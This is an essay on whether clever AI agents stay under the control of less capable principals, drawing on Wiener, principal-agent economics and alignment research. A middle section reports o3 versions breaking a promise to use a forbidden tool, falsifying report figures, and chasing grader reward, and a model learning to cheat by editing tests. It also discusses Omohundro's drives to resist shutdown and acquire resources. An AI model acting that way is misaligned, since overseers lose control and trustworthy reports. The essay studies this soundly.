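# Intelligence without authority: clever subordinates, less capable masters, and the control of advanced AI

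## What Wiener said about the Greek slave and the machine

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. During the Second World War he worked on a new anti-aircraft gun. Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision* recounts how this work led him and several colleagues to develop the study of systems that correct themselves by feedback, which Wiener named cybernetics. Soon after the war he began to write and lecture about how automatic machines would affect the people who used them. One question he raised was whether a master can stay in charge of a servant cleverer than himself. The same question now applies to AI systems, which advise people, act for them and outperform them at a growing number of tasks.

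Wiener's best-known answer is a single paragraph in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which *Science* printed on 6 May 1960. He adapted the text from a lecture he gave to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December 1959. Under the heading "Man and Slave", Wiener compared the learning machine to an educated Greek slave in ancient Rome who is brighter than his Roman owner.

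In economics, the principal is the person or body on whose behalf a task is done, and who has the right to give the orders. The agent is whoever or whatever does the task. In Wiener's comparison, the Roman is the principal and the Greek is the agent, and a client and a lawyer stand in the same relation. The capability gap is how far the agent surpasses the principal in knowledge or reasoning relevant to the task, so it varies with the task. A slave might far outdo his owner in philosophy but know less about the price of land. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its principals want it to pursue. Wiener's word was subservience, by which he meant a servant's readiness to do what the master wishes, in the way the master wishes.

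### The passage and its second version

Wiener brought up the slave while discussing war. He had just imagined a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear conflict. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to use a war game. If the game's rules for victory did not match what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing every interest the country had, "even that of national survival". Wiener wrote that this problem is very close to one of the great problems of slavery.

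Wiener grants that slavery is bad because it is cruel, but he argues that it is also self-contradictory. The owner wants a slave who is intelligent enough to help with the owner's tasks but also subservient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." In ancient times, he writes, a clever Greek philosopher kept as a slave must often have "dominated the actions of his master rather than obeyed his wishes." Similarly, he argues that as machines become more efficient and work at "a higher and higher psychological level", the machine dominance that the novelist Samuel Butler foresaw comes nearer.

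Read strictly, the sentence rules out only a perfect intellect in a perfectly obedient servant, because it says "complete". A moderately clever slave might still be obedient enough. The conclusion about machines requires a stronger claim, since the danger comes steadily nearer as machines improve only if each gain in intelligence reduces obedience.

The words "must have" show that Wiener is guessing what went on in such households. He names no slave, owner or ancient author. He seems to be guessing from the same principle that the Greek slave is meant to illustrate, so the example can't also count as evidence for it. We would have to check the ancient sources to learn whether educated slaves in Rome really controlled their owners.

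The *Science* text also gives no reason why intelligence should reduce obedience. A second version does give a reason. It appeared in a collection on minds and machines edited by the philosopher Sidney Hook, and Harris (2022) quotes the relevant lines in *The History of AI Rights Research*. Here Wiener sets cruelty aside because he does not expect anyone to feel responsible for a machine's welfare. He considers instead whether slavery works, and the contradictions "as to its effectiveness". People expect a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but these qualities are "by no means perfectly compatible". The more intelligent the slave, the more he will insist on his own way of doing things over the way his owner imposes, and to that extent "he will cease to be a slave".

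This is the sliding scale that the *Science* passage lacked, with the beginnings of a mechanism. The disagreement is over method. A slave might want the same harvest as his owner and still refuse to plough as he is told, because he thinks he knows better. His owner can see him disobeying, and can punish or sell him. Wiener treated this as the same problem as the Greek philosopher's, but an owner whose slave "dominates his actions" may believe that he is giving the orders himself, and that slave may never have disobeyed one.

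The second version may be older than the first. According to its library record, Hook (1960), *Dimensions of Mind*, is the proceedings of a New York symposium held on 15 and 16 May 1959, seven months before the Chicago lecture. However, Wiener could have revised either text before publication.

Readers soon stated the claim more strongly than Wiener had in either of his own wordings. In *The Thinking Machines*, a review of the collection for *The New Leader* in February 1961, the philosopher Frederick Schick reported Wiener as saying that intelligence and subservience are "incompatible virtues". The review also mentions machines that might rebel by rejecting instructions that experience had taught them would not serve their original purposes. This is an unusual kind of rebellion, because the machines would disobey a new order so as to keep following an earlier one.

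### How the slave differs from the genie

Most of the *Science* article is about other dangers. It mainly argues against the popular and reassuring view that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put into it, so a machine must always stay open to human interference. Wiener's counterexample was a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM, who disputed Wiener's conclusions in print later that year. The program scored each legal move using a weighted combination of factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, then played the move with the highest score. From time to time it stopped playing and reviewed the record of past games to find the weights that best fitted the games won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that such machines escape the fully effective control of their makers.

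The checkers example carries less weight than Wiener put on it. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he notes that Samuel was by his own account no expert at checkers and could win again with a little more instruction and practice. The program's advantage was therefore small, temporary and confined to one board game. The clever slave was a forecast, since Wiener also concedes in the 1960 article that the brain was still much the better instrument in the higher areas of logic, and that for a long time it would stay ahead at some level, even if that level kept shifting upwards.

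Wiener's more immediate worry was speed, which can make even an unintelligent machine hard to control. People steer by feedback. They act, look at the result and correct, so they need information as well as the power to act. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel where his limbs are. An operator may have a working off switch and still not use it in time, since "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener's example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner may be bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles that nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

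Wiener also worried about badly framed wishes. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterwards a man from the factory where his son works comes to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. Wiener drew the moral that people using machines whose actions are fast and irrevocable had better be quite sure "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire, and not "a colorful imitation of it". This is an early statement of part of the alignment problem.

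The Greek slave poses a different problem from the monkey's paw, one that careful wording can't prevent. In the story of the paw, the father got exactly what he asked for, and a more careful wish would have saved his son. The slave may be given a flawless order and understand it, including everything his master left unsaid, and still do something else or talk his master into wanting something else.

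Greater intelligence also has opposite effects in the two cases. A more intelligent genie would see that the father wanted his son alive, so it would be less likely to do harm by taking a wish literally. But a more intelligent slave is harder to control, if Wiener is right. An engineer who tries to solve the first problem by building a machine that better understands what people mean could therefore create the second. That depends on whether understanding people's wishes better makes the machine any more inclined to go against them, and Wiener's only support for this is the example of the Greek slave.

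Wiener himself did not keep the two dangers apart. The war game that leads into the slave passage is an example of the badly framed wish, in which the machine follows its rules and the country perishes. His list of tales about literal-minded magic also includes the genie of the *Arabian Nights*, but the danger there is the genie's vow to destroy the fisherman who lets him out of the bottle, not that he takes orders too literally.

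Wiener had drawn the distinction more clearly in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, heavily revised in 1954), which separates machines of the Monkey's Paw type from machines of the bottled-djinnee type. A decision-making machine of the first type cannot learn and is completely literal-minded. One of the second type can learn, and it need not decide as its owners would have decided, or in a way they would accept. The slave he described in 1960 closely resembles the djinnee. By the time of *God and Golem, Inc.*, though, Wiener expected learning machines to be literal-minded too, so that a machine set to play for victory would take nothing else into account. He never settled whether the danger of learning machines is this literal-mindedness or the djinnee's independence.

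### What Butler had foreseen

The "catastrophe" in the slave passage comes from Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand. On 13 June 1863 the *Press* of Christchurch printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". Butler begins with the lever, the wedge, the screw and the pulley, which he calls primordial types of mechanical life, and treats later machinery as their descendants. He argued that machines were evolving and gaining ground on people every day, and would eventually become their masters, though probably kind ones. Machines would need people to feed them, mend them and help them reproduce, so people would be to machines roughly what farm animals are to people. According to Osborne, in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, Butler later worked the letter into his novel *Erewhon* (1872) as the chapter "The Book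 of the Machines".

Butler's machines win because people come to depend on them and spend their lives tending them, not because the machines outwit anyone. *The Human Use of Human Beings* gives much the same reading of Butler, in which machines that cannot act by themselves conquer mankind by using men as their subordinate organs. In 1960 Wiener kept Butler's outcome but changed how the machines reach it. He said that the machines of Butler's day had involved only power, while the new ones involved "a certain degree of thinking and communication".

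How seriously Wiener took the prediction varied. In *Cybernetics* (1948), in a passage that Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reproduces, he called the dominance of the machines "a most immediate and non-metaphorical problem". He was much less worried in the revised *Human Use of Human Beings*, where he said Butler should not be taken too seriously. He discussed a "governing machine" that a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, had imagined in *Le Monde*, and found it far too crude to take control of humanity by its own action. He thought the real danger was that some group of people would use such machines to control everyone else. But in 1960 he wrote that the catastrophe was coming "nearer and nearer". Samuel's program is a likely reason for the change, since the revised book had described the technique of building learning machines as still very imperfect,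 and by 1959 the program was beating Samuel at checkers.

### Other slaves in Wiener's books

Comparing machines to slaves was not new. The word "robot" comes from the Czech for forced labour, through Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, in which, as Harris notes, the robots rise against their makers. Wiener had used the comparison for years, mostly to make a point about wages. The 1948 passage in Radical Notes describes "mechanical slaves" whose labour has most of the economic properties of slave labour, without the demoralizing effects of human cruelty. *The Human Use of Human Beings* calls the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor". Anyone who competes with a slave has to accept a slave's terms, and Wiener expected unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like a pleasant joke. In these passages the slave threatens free workers, while his owner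 profits, at least until the economy crashes.

*God and Golem, Inc.* returns to the owner. Wiener describes a type of powerful man who chooses meek, self-effacing subordinates wholly at his disposal. He says this makes them "generally ineffective" once they stop acting as limbs of their master's brain. This is the same trade-off between obedience and initiative that Wiener described in 1960, now seen from the master's side, and it again rests on his impression of people he had met. Such a man is delighted to find a machine that can do the work efficiently and never talks back. Wiener thought he should be less pleased, because the machine is like the Slave of the Lamp in the Aladdin story, who wants no day off but won't give his master even a questioning glance when he is about to do something wrong.

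Wiener also returns to the Greek philosopher. Gadget-minded people, he writes, imagine that automation will relieve them of difficult thinking, as a learned slave might have done for a Roman. In the 1960 version, the slave's thinking had led the master to lose control of his own actions. Here it is simply a service, and the mistake is to expect the same service from a machine. A goal-seeking machine will not necessarily seek its owners' goals unless they design it to, and they must foresee every step of the process when they design it, whereas a person would look some way ahead and think again when difficulties arose.

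## The right to decide and the power to decide

Wiener wrote that the clever slave dominated his master's actions "rather than obeyed his wishes", as if a slave could not do both. But a slave could decide nearly everything his master does and still give him what he wants, or leave most decisions to his master and ruin him with a single one. Whether the slave's cleverness was bad for his Roman master therefore depends on distinctions that Wiener did not draw.

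Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision, whoever holds the right. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) built a theory on this distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They took the idea from Max Weber, who noticed that officials who own none of a bureaucracy's resources may still have substantial control over it. Shareholders, for example, have little control over their board of directors. The top executives may dominate the board, and they in turn often approve the divisions' proposals without scrutiny.

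Influence is wider than real authority, since it includes any effect on someone's decision, even advice that the person weighs and rejects. Manipulation is defined by how someone influences a decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), philosophers usually distinguish it from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about whether it consists in bypassing a person's reason, tricking them or pressuring them. Usurpation means taking the right to decide or preventing its holder from using it. A steward who argues for selling a field has influence. If his master always sells what he recommends, the steward has real authority. If the steward hides offers he dislikes, he is manipulating his master. If he forges his master's seal and sells the field himself, he has usurped the decision.

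### Dahl's definition and the trusted adviser

The best-known definition of power, from the political scientist Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957), covers all of these. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B "would not otherwise do". Dahl measured this as the probability that B acts when A intervenes, minus the probability that B would act anyway. If a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and the chance rises to 99 in 100 when his professor threatens to fail him, the professor's power is 0.98. A man on a street corner who orders passing drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would do so anyway.

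Dahl's measure works well for threats but badly for advice. Suppose a Roman plans to ship his grain on Tuesday but waits because his slave, who knows the weather, warns him of a storm. By that measure, the slave has as much power as if he had invented the storm to help a rival merchant. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, points out that the definition covers force, coercion, manipulation and rational persuasion, and Dahl himself noted that his measure does not depend on what A intends. Dahl compares what B did with what B would have done if A had kept quiet. For advice, it is more useful to compare what B did with what B would have done if he had known everything the adviser knew. By that comparison, the honest slave changed nothing, because a Roman who knew about the storm would have waited too.

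Finding out who had an idea first isn't enough to show who holds power either. Dahl imagines a corporation whose president is obeyed at once whenever he announces a new policy. An investigator then discovers that the head of sales had suggested every one of those policies to him beforehand. Dahl thought that records of this kind would show a good deal about who is really in charge. But he also describes a senator who takes no position, guesses how the majority will vote and votes the same way. A ranking based on votes would put this "chameleon" at the top, although the Senate controls him and he controls nobody. The head of sales might be a chameleon too, proposing only what he thinks the president already wants. The president would then still be running the company, even though the head of sales suggested every policy first and saw it adopted.

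### Why an owner approves what she has not checked

Aghion and Tirole's model has a separate quantity for how well the agent's choices suit the principal. Suppose an owner (the principal) and her manager (the agent) must choose one of at least three projects, or none. The projects look alike at first. Each would bring her some profit and him some private benefit, such as easier work or better career prospects. Doing nothing brings both of them zero, and each would do so badly from at least one project that neither would choose blindly.

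Both then investigate. The owner has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the manager has probability e. Otherwise, they learn nothing. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, but each further increase takes more effort than the last. If the owner is informed, she picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her, without needing the manager. If only the manager is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

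She approves because of congruence, written α, which is the probability that what the agent prefers is also good for the principal. In the simplest version of the model only two projects are worth considering, her favourite and his. α is the chance that these are the same project, and if they differ, his is worth nothing to her. Before she subtracts the cost of her own investigation, her expected return is

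EB + (1 − E)eαB.

If E is 0.2, e is 0.9 and α is 0.6, the owner makes an informed choice in 20% of decisions. The manager has no right to decide anything, but his choice stands in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of decisions. In the remaining 8%, neither of them knows enough to act. The owner's return is 0.2 + (0.72 × 0.6), or 0.632 of the full benefit B, which is more than three times the 0.2 she would get without the manager.

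He does use his knowledge for his own benefit. In 28.8% of all decisions, she approves a project that she would have rejected if she had known what he knew. An observer would find this hard to see, because she overrules him only when both are informed and they disagree, which happens in 7.2% of decisions. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their agents as one way to measure real authority, but they warn that an agent may not bother to propose a project he expects to be rejected. Approvals are also ambiguous, because the owner has sometimes checked the project and agreed with him.

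The formal right to decide is worth surprisingly little to an owner who usually doesn't know enough to object. If she gave the manager that right too, and both kept working as hard as before, her return would fall to 0.56. The difference is exactly that 7.2%, the cases in which she would have overruled him.

She could learn more, but investigation takes time, and a good manager makes it less worthwhile. Without a manager, she would gain the whole of B by becoming informed. With this one, she can already expect 0.54 of B by approving what he brings her, so learning for herself adds only 0.46. Investigating more also gives him less reason to find anything out, because she ignores his findings whenever she is informed.

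She would therefore like to promise not to look too closely, but he has no reason to believe her, because she would overrule him once she knew better. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that she would be better off playing golf, if she could commit to staying on the course. Their answer is overload, since an owner with too many subordinates can't check on them all, and the subordinates know it. In the model, she always gains from taking on more of them than would be worthwhile if their behaviour stayed the same.

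The most important assumption behind these results is that the manager's favourite project is, on average, better for her than nothing. If it lost her 0.3 of B on average, blind approval would leave her with slightly less than zero, and she should refuse whatever she could not judge for herself. Aghion and Tirole also assume that she knows how congruent he is, that he does not respond to money, and that an informed person is never mistaken. In their model, an uninformed manager admits his ignorance and nobody can seize the right to decide. They mostly leave aside the problem of whether to believe an expert who has an interest in the answer.

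In practice a principal has to guess at both ability and congruence. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) argues that AI systems may acquire informal authority through "real or perceived" capabilities, as users get into the habit of deferring to them. An overrated adviser can have as much real authority as a good one. An adviser can also have real authority without making the final recommendation. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI in management, and concludes that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off.

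### Directed but not harmed

In the model, how much the agent directs the principal and how well he serves her are different quantities. The manager determined 72% of the owner's actions, and in most of those cases he did what she would have wanted. Wiener's warning, with its "rather than", overlooks the possibility that an agent can direct the principal and still serve her. The warning would hold if α fell enough as e rose, so that cleverer agents were also less congruent, but nothing in the model makes that happen. If the manager became certain to find out everything, the owner would be worse off than before only if congruence dropped from 0.6 to below 0.54.

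The philosopher Robert Sparrow would say that this misses what is wrong with having a master. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), he uses Philip Pettit's definition of domination, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain of the other's choices. A kind master still dominates, since "the pets of kind owners are still pets". Sparrow argues that power is compatible with the freedom of the people under it only if they can effectively resist it. He concedes that a superintelligent machine guaranteed never to want to harm anyone pushes these intuitions to their limits, but he thinks people would still be unfree because the machine could harm them if it wanted to.

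Someone who cares only about results may not be moved by this, but they still have a practical reason to care whether the owner can resist. She may have misjudged her manager, and if she discovers that α is 0.1, knowing this helps her only if she can still act on it.

For any clever subordinate, we can ask whether the principal would endorse a decision if fully informed, and whether the principal could reverse it. Reversal is often possible but difficult. In what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the agent may start without permission and the principal can stop him later, but the difficulty of doing so means she steps in only when the stakes are high enough. Impeaching a president is one of their examples.

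A delegation can become harder to revoke without any change in the rules. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) argues that this happens once AI has replaced human expertise in a public office, because of lost capability and sunk costs. Requiring a human signature is not enough to keep the delegation revocable. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats human approval as substantive only when the approver can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks and override the recommendation in practice.

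### A pilot, a doctor, a valet and a regent

When a harbour pilot comes aboard a ship, the law divides formal authority between the pilot and the master. According to testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, reproduced on openparliament.ca, the pilot has the conduct of the vessel while the master stays in command, and the master may take over only if he believes the pilot is endangering the ship or crew. Under international rules quoted by Steamship Mutual, a ship insurer, the pilot's presence "does not relieve the master" of his duties, and the ship's officers must ensure that someone monitors the pilot at all times.

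The master's and pilot's interests are almost certainly congruent, since neither wants the ship to run aground. But pilots can be wrong, which Aghion and Tirole's informed agents never are. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine investigation report SM9501*, a study of how masters and pilots work together, begins with the *Concert Express*, which ran aground in Halifax Harbour on 7 June 1992. She was under a pilot's conduct in dense fog, manoeuvring around a ship at anchor. No master would have endorsed that course if he had known it would put the ship aground. A master can take back the conduct of his ship, but if he needs a pilot because he doesn't know the harbour, he may not recognise the danger in time, much like Wiener's operator with the off switch.

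With a doctor, the difficulty is what counts as "fully informed". A patient has the formal right to refuse an operation, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to accept one if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Both statements give the same information, but a patient might endorse the operation after hearing one and reject it after hearing the other. It seems reasonable to require that she would endorse it under either wording. Some writers reply that the surgeon has to choose one wording or the other, so choosing deliberately can't be manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a crowded subway car, where a passenger can't avoid bumping into people but still may not push a rival for a job out of the door.

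Even if the surgeon is right about the operation and the patient would endorse the decision, he has still manipulated her into it, and a good result does not change that. She can withdraw her consent until the operation begins, but not afterwards.

Bertie Wooster, the rich and idle narrator of P. G. Wodehouse's comic stories, is about as well served as a principal can be. In "Jeeves Takes Charge" (1916), his fiancée Florence orders him to stop his uncle's scandalous memoirs from reaching the publisher. Jeeves, his new valet, secretly posts the manuscript, and Florence breaks off the engagement. Bertie sacks Jeeves, but takes him back after looking into a book of ethical theory that Florence had given him to improve his mind and thinking about a lifetime of it. Jeeves had defied Bertie's stated wishes but served the ones he turned out to have. Bertie had the power to dismiss Jeeves and used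 it, but the engagement was already over. Jeeves had also told him how unsuitable Florence was before Bertie took him back. A principal's endorsement is weaker evidence of good service when the agent has helped to produce it, so the best evidence here is Bertie's reaction to the book, which came from Florence.

A regency exists to keep decisions away from a child king, so he is not supposed to be able to take them back from his regent. The fair test of those decisions is whether he would approve of them as an informed adult. Until he grows up, others, such as a council or a parliament, must restrain the regent on his behalf, and they may fail. Richard, Duke of Gloucester, became protector for the twelve-year-old Edward V in the spring of 1483 and had taken the crown for himself by the end of June. Edward III did gain power, but he needed force to do it. Roger Mortimer, his mother's lover,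 ruled England in his name without ever holding the title of regent. In October 1330, when Edward was seventeen and had been king for more than three years, he had armed men seize Mortimer at Nottingham Castle so that he could start governing.

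## Do intelligence and obedience conflict?

Wiener believed that cleverness itself makes a servant less obedient, but he never set out his argument in steps. The argument below is a rough reconstruction from both of his versions.

1. An owner wants an intelligent slave, because an intelligent slave is more useful.
2. He also wants a subservient slave, who does what his owner wishes in the way his owner wishes.
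3. The more intelligent a slave is, the less subservient he will be.
4. So the owner cannot have as much of both qualities as he wants.
5. A slave who is cleverer than his owner and no longer subservient ends up directing him.
6. Machines are becoming more intelligent, and their owners stand where the Roman stood.
7. So machines will end up directing their owners.

Premise 3 does most of the work, and there are at least three ways to read it.

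It could mean that a cleverer servant has a stronger will of his own. Wiener's remark that the slave will insist on his own way of doing things suggests this. The argument then depends on every premise on the list, and also on the slave's wishes moving further from his owner's as he gets cleverer.

Or it could mean that a servant who only follows orders has no use for his intelligence, because someone else has already made the decisions. That would be true even of a devoted slave. But this reading depends on the second half of premise 2, "in the way his owner wishes", and an owner who cares only about results can drop that requirement. It also supports the argument only as far as step 4, since a slave who is allowed to use his own judgement might use it entirely for his owner's good.

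Wiener's point could also be that a master cannot check work he does not understand. Wiener came close to saying this in 1960, when he wrote that programming techniques leave designers and operators without an effective grasp of "the real tactical intentions" behind many of a machine's operations. This doesn't support premise 3, because the slave may be perfectly subservient even if his owner can't tell. It directly supports step 5 instead, and it requires a capability gap. Aghion and Tirole's owner approved most of her manager's projects unchecked and benefited, so unchecked work does harm only if the servant makes mistakes or wants something different from his master. The danger Wiener had in mind therefore depends mostly on whether cleverness gives a servant a will of his own.

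### Samuel's reply and what training has done to it

Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program was Wiener's main example, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960 that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either those the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Apart from rare malfunctions, he held, a machine puts out only what people have put in. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or think the human will is an illusion.

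Samuel held to this for the rest of his career. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) complained of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" in Wiener's later work, and of people "flaying the computer for man's failings". He also found that Wiener had agreed with him in 1952, when he wrote that the dangers of the machine were not those of an independent will but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". According to Samuel, Wiener was relaxed then because he believed that computers would always be far simpler than brains. By 1981 Samuel thought that this gap was closing fast, but he still accepted Wiener's earlier conclusion.

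Samuel's reply suits a program whose aim somebody wrote down. His checkers program learned how to weigh its pieces, but Samuel gave it the aim of winning. Developers do not write down a modern language model's aims in this way. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers choose the grader, but they have to find out afterwards what disposition the training has produced.

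It is difficult to tell whether a model cares about the grader's verdict or about what its developers intended, because both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what the models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained copies of each on invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. Another learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted, never how a model behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

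The researchers then gave each copy a coding job that it could finish only with a forbidden editing tool, which it had promised a supervisor not to use. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Before it had seen any of the documents, its rate was close to 87%. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying figures in a regulatory report, gave a similar result. During training, the model's beliefs about the grader also came to affect its choices more in matters as trivial as single or double quotation marks. When the documents instead contrasted what users wanted with what leadership wanted, the difference in behavior changed comparatively little during training.

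Samuel could still call this a subsidiary intention, and he would be right that the behaviour came from OpenAI's choice of grader, which the model learned to follow. But he also said that programmers specify such intentions in advance. Nobody at OpenAI specified this one, and the researchers needed elaborate experiments to discover it. Wiener's argument applies to any machine that reliably aims at something its principal does not want, as the late version of o3 did, whether or not the machine has free will or feelings.

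It is less clear that intelligence caused the change. The late version was more capable than the early one, but it had also spent longer learning what a grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later versions had absorbed the documents better, and concluded that this did not adequately explain the change. They also tested another model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained it on coding tasks where it learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one point of coding style, the average difference made by the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. This increase seems to come more from what the training rewarded than from any gain in intelligence.

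The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. A released model would also have had safety training. The late version became more obedient to the grader rather than less obedient in general, as a slave might ignore his owner and watch the overseer who hands out the rations.

### Can any goal go with any intelligence?

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Skill at finding means does not determine which ends an agent has. A brilliant planner might want to make as many paperclips as possible, or to do whatever its owner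 asks.

If Bostrom is right, an agent can be both completely intelligent and completely subservient, and premise 3 does not follow from the nature of intelligence. Some philosophers would disagree because they think anyone who fully understands what is right will be moved to do it. On their view, a sufficiently intelligent slave would refuse wicked orders, so Wiener would be right, though for a reason he never gave. Bostrom's definition of intelligence avoids this dispute because it covers only skill at getting what one wants.

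Wiener's example of the Greek slave combines two changes, and Wiener attributes their whole effect to intelligence. The philosopher's education widened the capability gap, while his capture lowered congruence. He seems to be a good example of the conflict because it is so easy to imagine him scheming. But he wanted his freedom before any Roman bought him, and a stupid man captured in the same city would have wanted it too. Cleverness gave the philosopher better means of getting what he wanted.

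Orthogonality is only a claim about what is possible, though. It doesn't predict which goals a particular kind of training will produce, and according to a second argument, many of the possible goals would lead to trouble. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, began *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers take special care, he argued, it will resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It doesn't need a fear of death to resist being turned off, only the ability to work out that it can't win games once it is off. Bostrom generalised the argument in his 2012 paper. Whatever an agent's final goal, it will usually do better if it survives, keeps its present goals, becomes more capable and gains resources. These are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues for the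 sake of something else. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, relies on them in his warnings about AI.

This gives Wiener a version of premise 3 that doesn't depend on resentment. Unlike a thermostat, a cleverer agent can work out that staying switched on would help it keep a room warm, and it can also see more ways to make sure it stays on.

How badly this conflicts with obedience depends on the agent's goal. Suppose a slave wants only to bring in the wheat, as his owner told him to in the spring. If his owner now tells him to plough it under and plant vines, the slave has a reason to disobey. Schick's rebellious machines were in the same position. A slave who wants to do whatever his owner is telling him at the moment will drop his sickle at once. But he has a reason to interfere with the orders themselves, since he is best off with an owner who asks for easy things. A slave who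 is unsure what his owner wants has a further reason to let himself be stopped, because the order to stop is evidence of what his owner wants.

Omohundro described these drives as tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. An agent with a short task and little chance of winning a struggle also gains nothing by starting one. So the argument supports a warning about machines with carelessly chosen goals, and suggests that the warning will matter more as machines become more capable. It does not establish Wiener's claim that the idea of an intelligent and obedient servant is contradictory.

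Both kinds of goal may explain o3's behaviour. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might pursue the grader's approval as an end in itself or to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding modification. Their test can't distinguish these, because both kinds of model follow the grader while it is there. A model of the second kind would have no reason to keep seeking approval once its supervisors could no longer affect that other objective.

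### Obeying an order and serving its purpose

In the first book of the *Politics*, Aristotle described a servant with exactly as much intelligence as his master needs. He divided tools into lifeless ones, such as a ship's rudder, and living ones, such as the pilot's look-out. He counted slaves as living tools and wrote that masters would not need them if shuttles could weave by themselves. He thought that some people are slaves by nature, able to follow someone else's reasoning but not to deliberate for themselves. Since the master plans and the slave carries out the plan, Aristotle held that they share an interest.

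If there were people like this, they would suit Wiener's owner perfectly, since they could understand an order without having a view about it. But Aristotle's household needs some slaves who can deliberate. He says that masters who can afford it leave the running of the house to a steward so that they can spend their time on politics or philosophy. The steward, who in Greece was often a slave, has to decide how much grain to store and whom to send to the fields. Aristotle also would not have classed Wiener's Greek philosopher as a natural slave. The philosopher would be a slave only by law and force, and Aristotle admitted that such a slave has no friendship or common interest with his master.

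The steward is useful because his master does not tell him everything. An order is a short description of something the master wants, given before he knows what will happen. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle mentions hasty servants who run off before their master has finished speaking and then get the order wrong. Workers who "work to rule" deliberately defeat the purpose of their orders by following every regulation so exactly that the business slows down. A subordinate can also serve the purpose of his orders by disobeying one. At Copenhagen in 1801 Nelson, whose boldness Wiener praises in the 1960 article, ignored his commander's signal to break off the action and won the battle, achieving what the fleet had come for.

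So intelligence conflicts with doing exactly what one is told, but serving a purpose requires it. Wiener's idea of subservience includes both obeying orders and serving a purpose. A master who separates the two gets more use out of a clever servant, but he loses the simplest test of loyalty, which is whether the servant did as he was told. A servant who disobeys for selfish reasons can always claim he was serving the purpose.

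OpenAI has made much the same choice in the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its AI systems to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, explains that as models get smarter and their actions matter more, they have to go beyond the specific instructions they receive. They should understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when the instructions don't cover a situation. An instruction is ordinarily the clearest signal of what someone values, but it doesn't fully capture those values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should also inform a model's understanding of what people want.

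This freedom has limits. OpenAI sets firm boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within what both allow. When instructions conflict, a "chain of command" determines which one the model follows. OpenAI had already explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that its models follow this chain and do not pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. A model may therefore use its intelligence to work out what its principals want, but it may not choose other principals or replace their aims with better ones.

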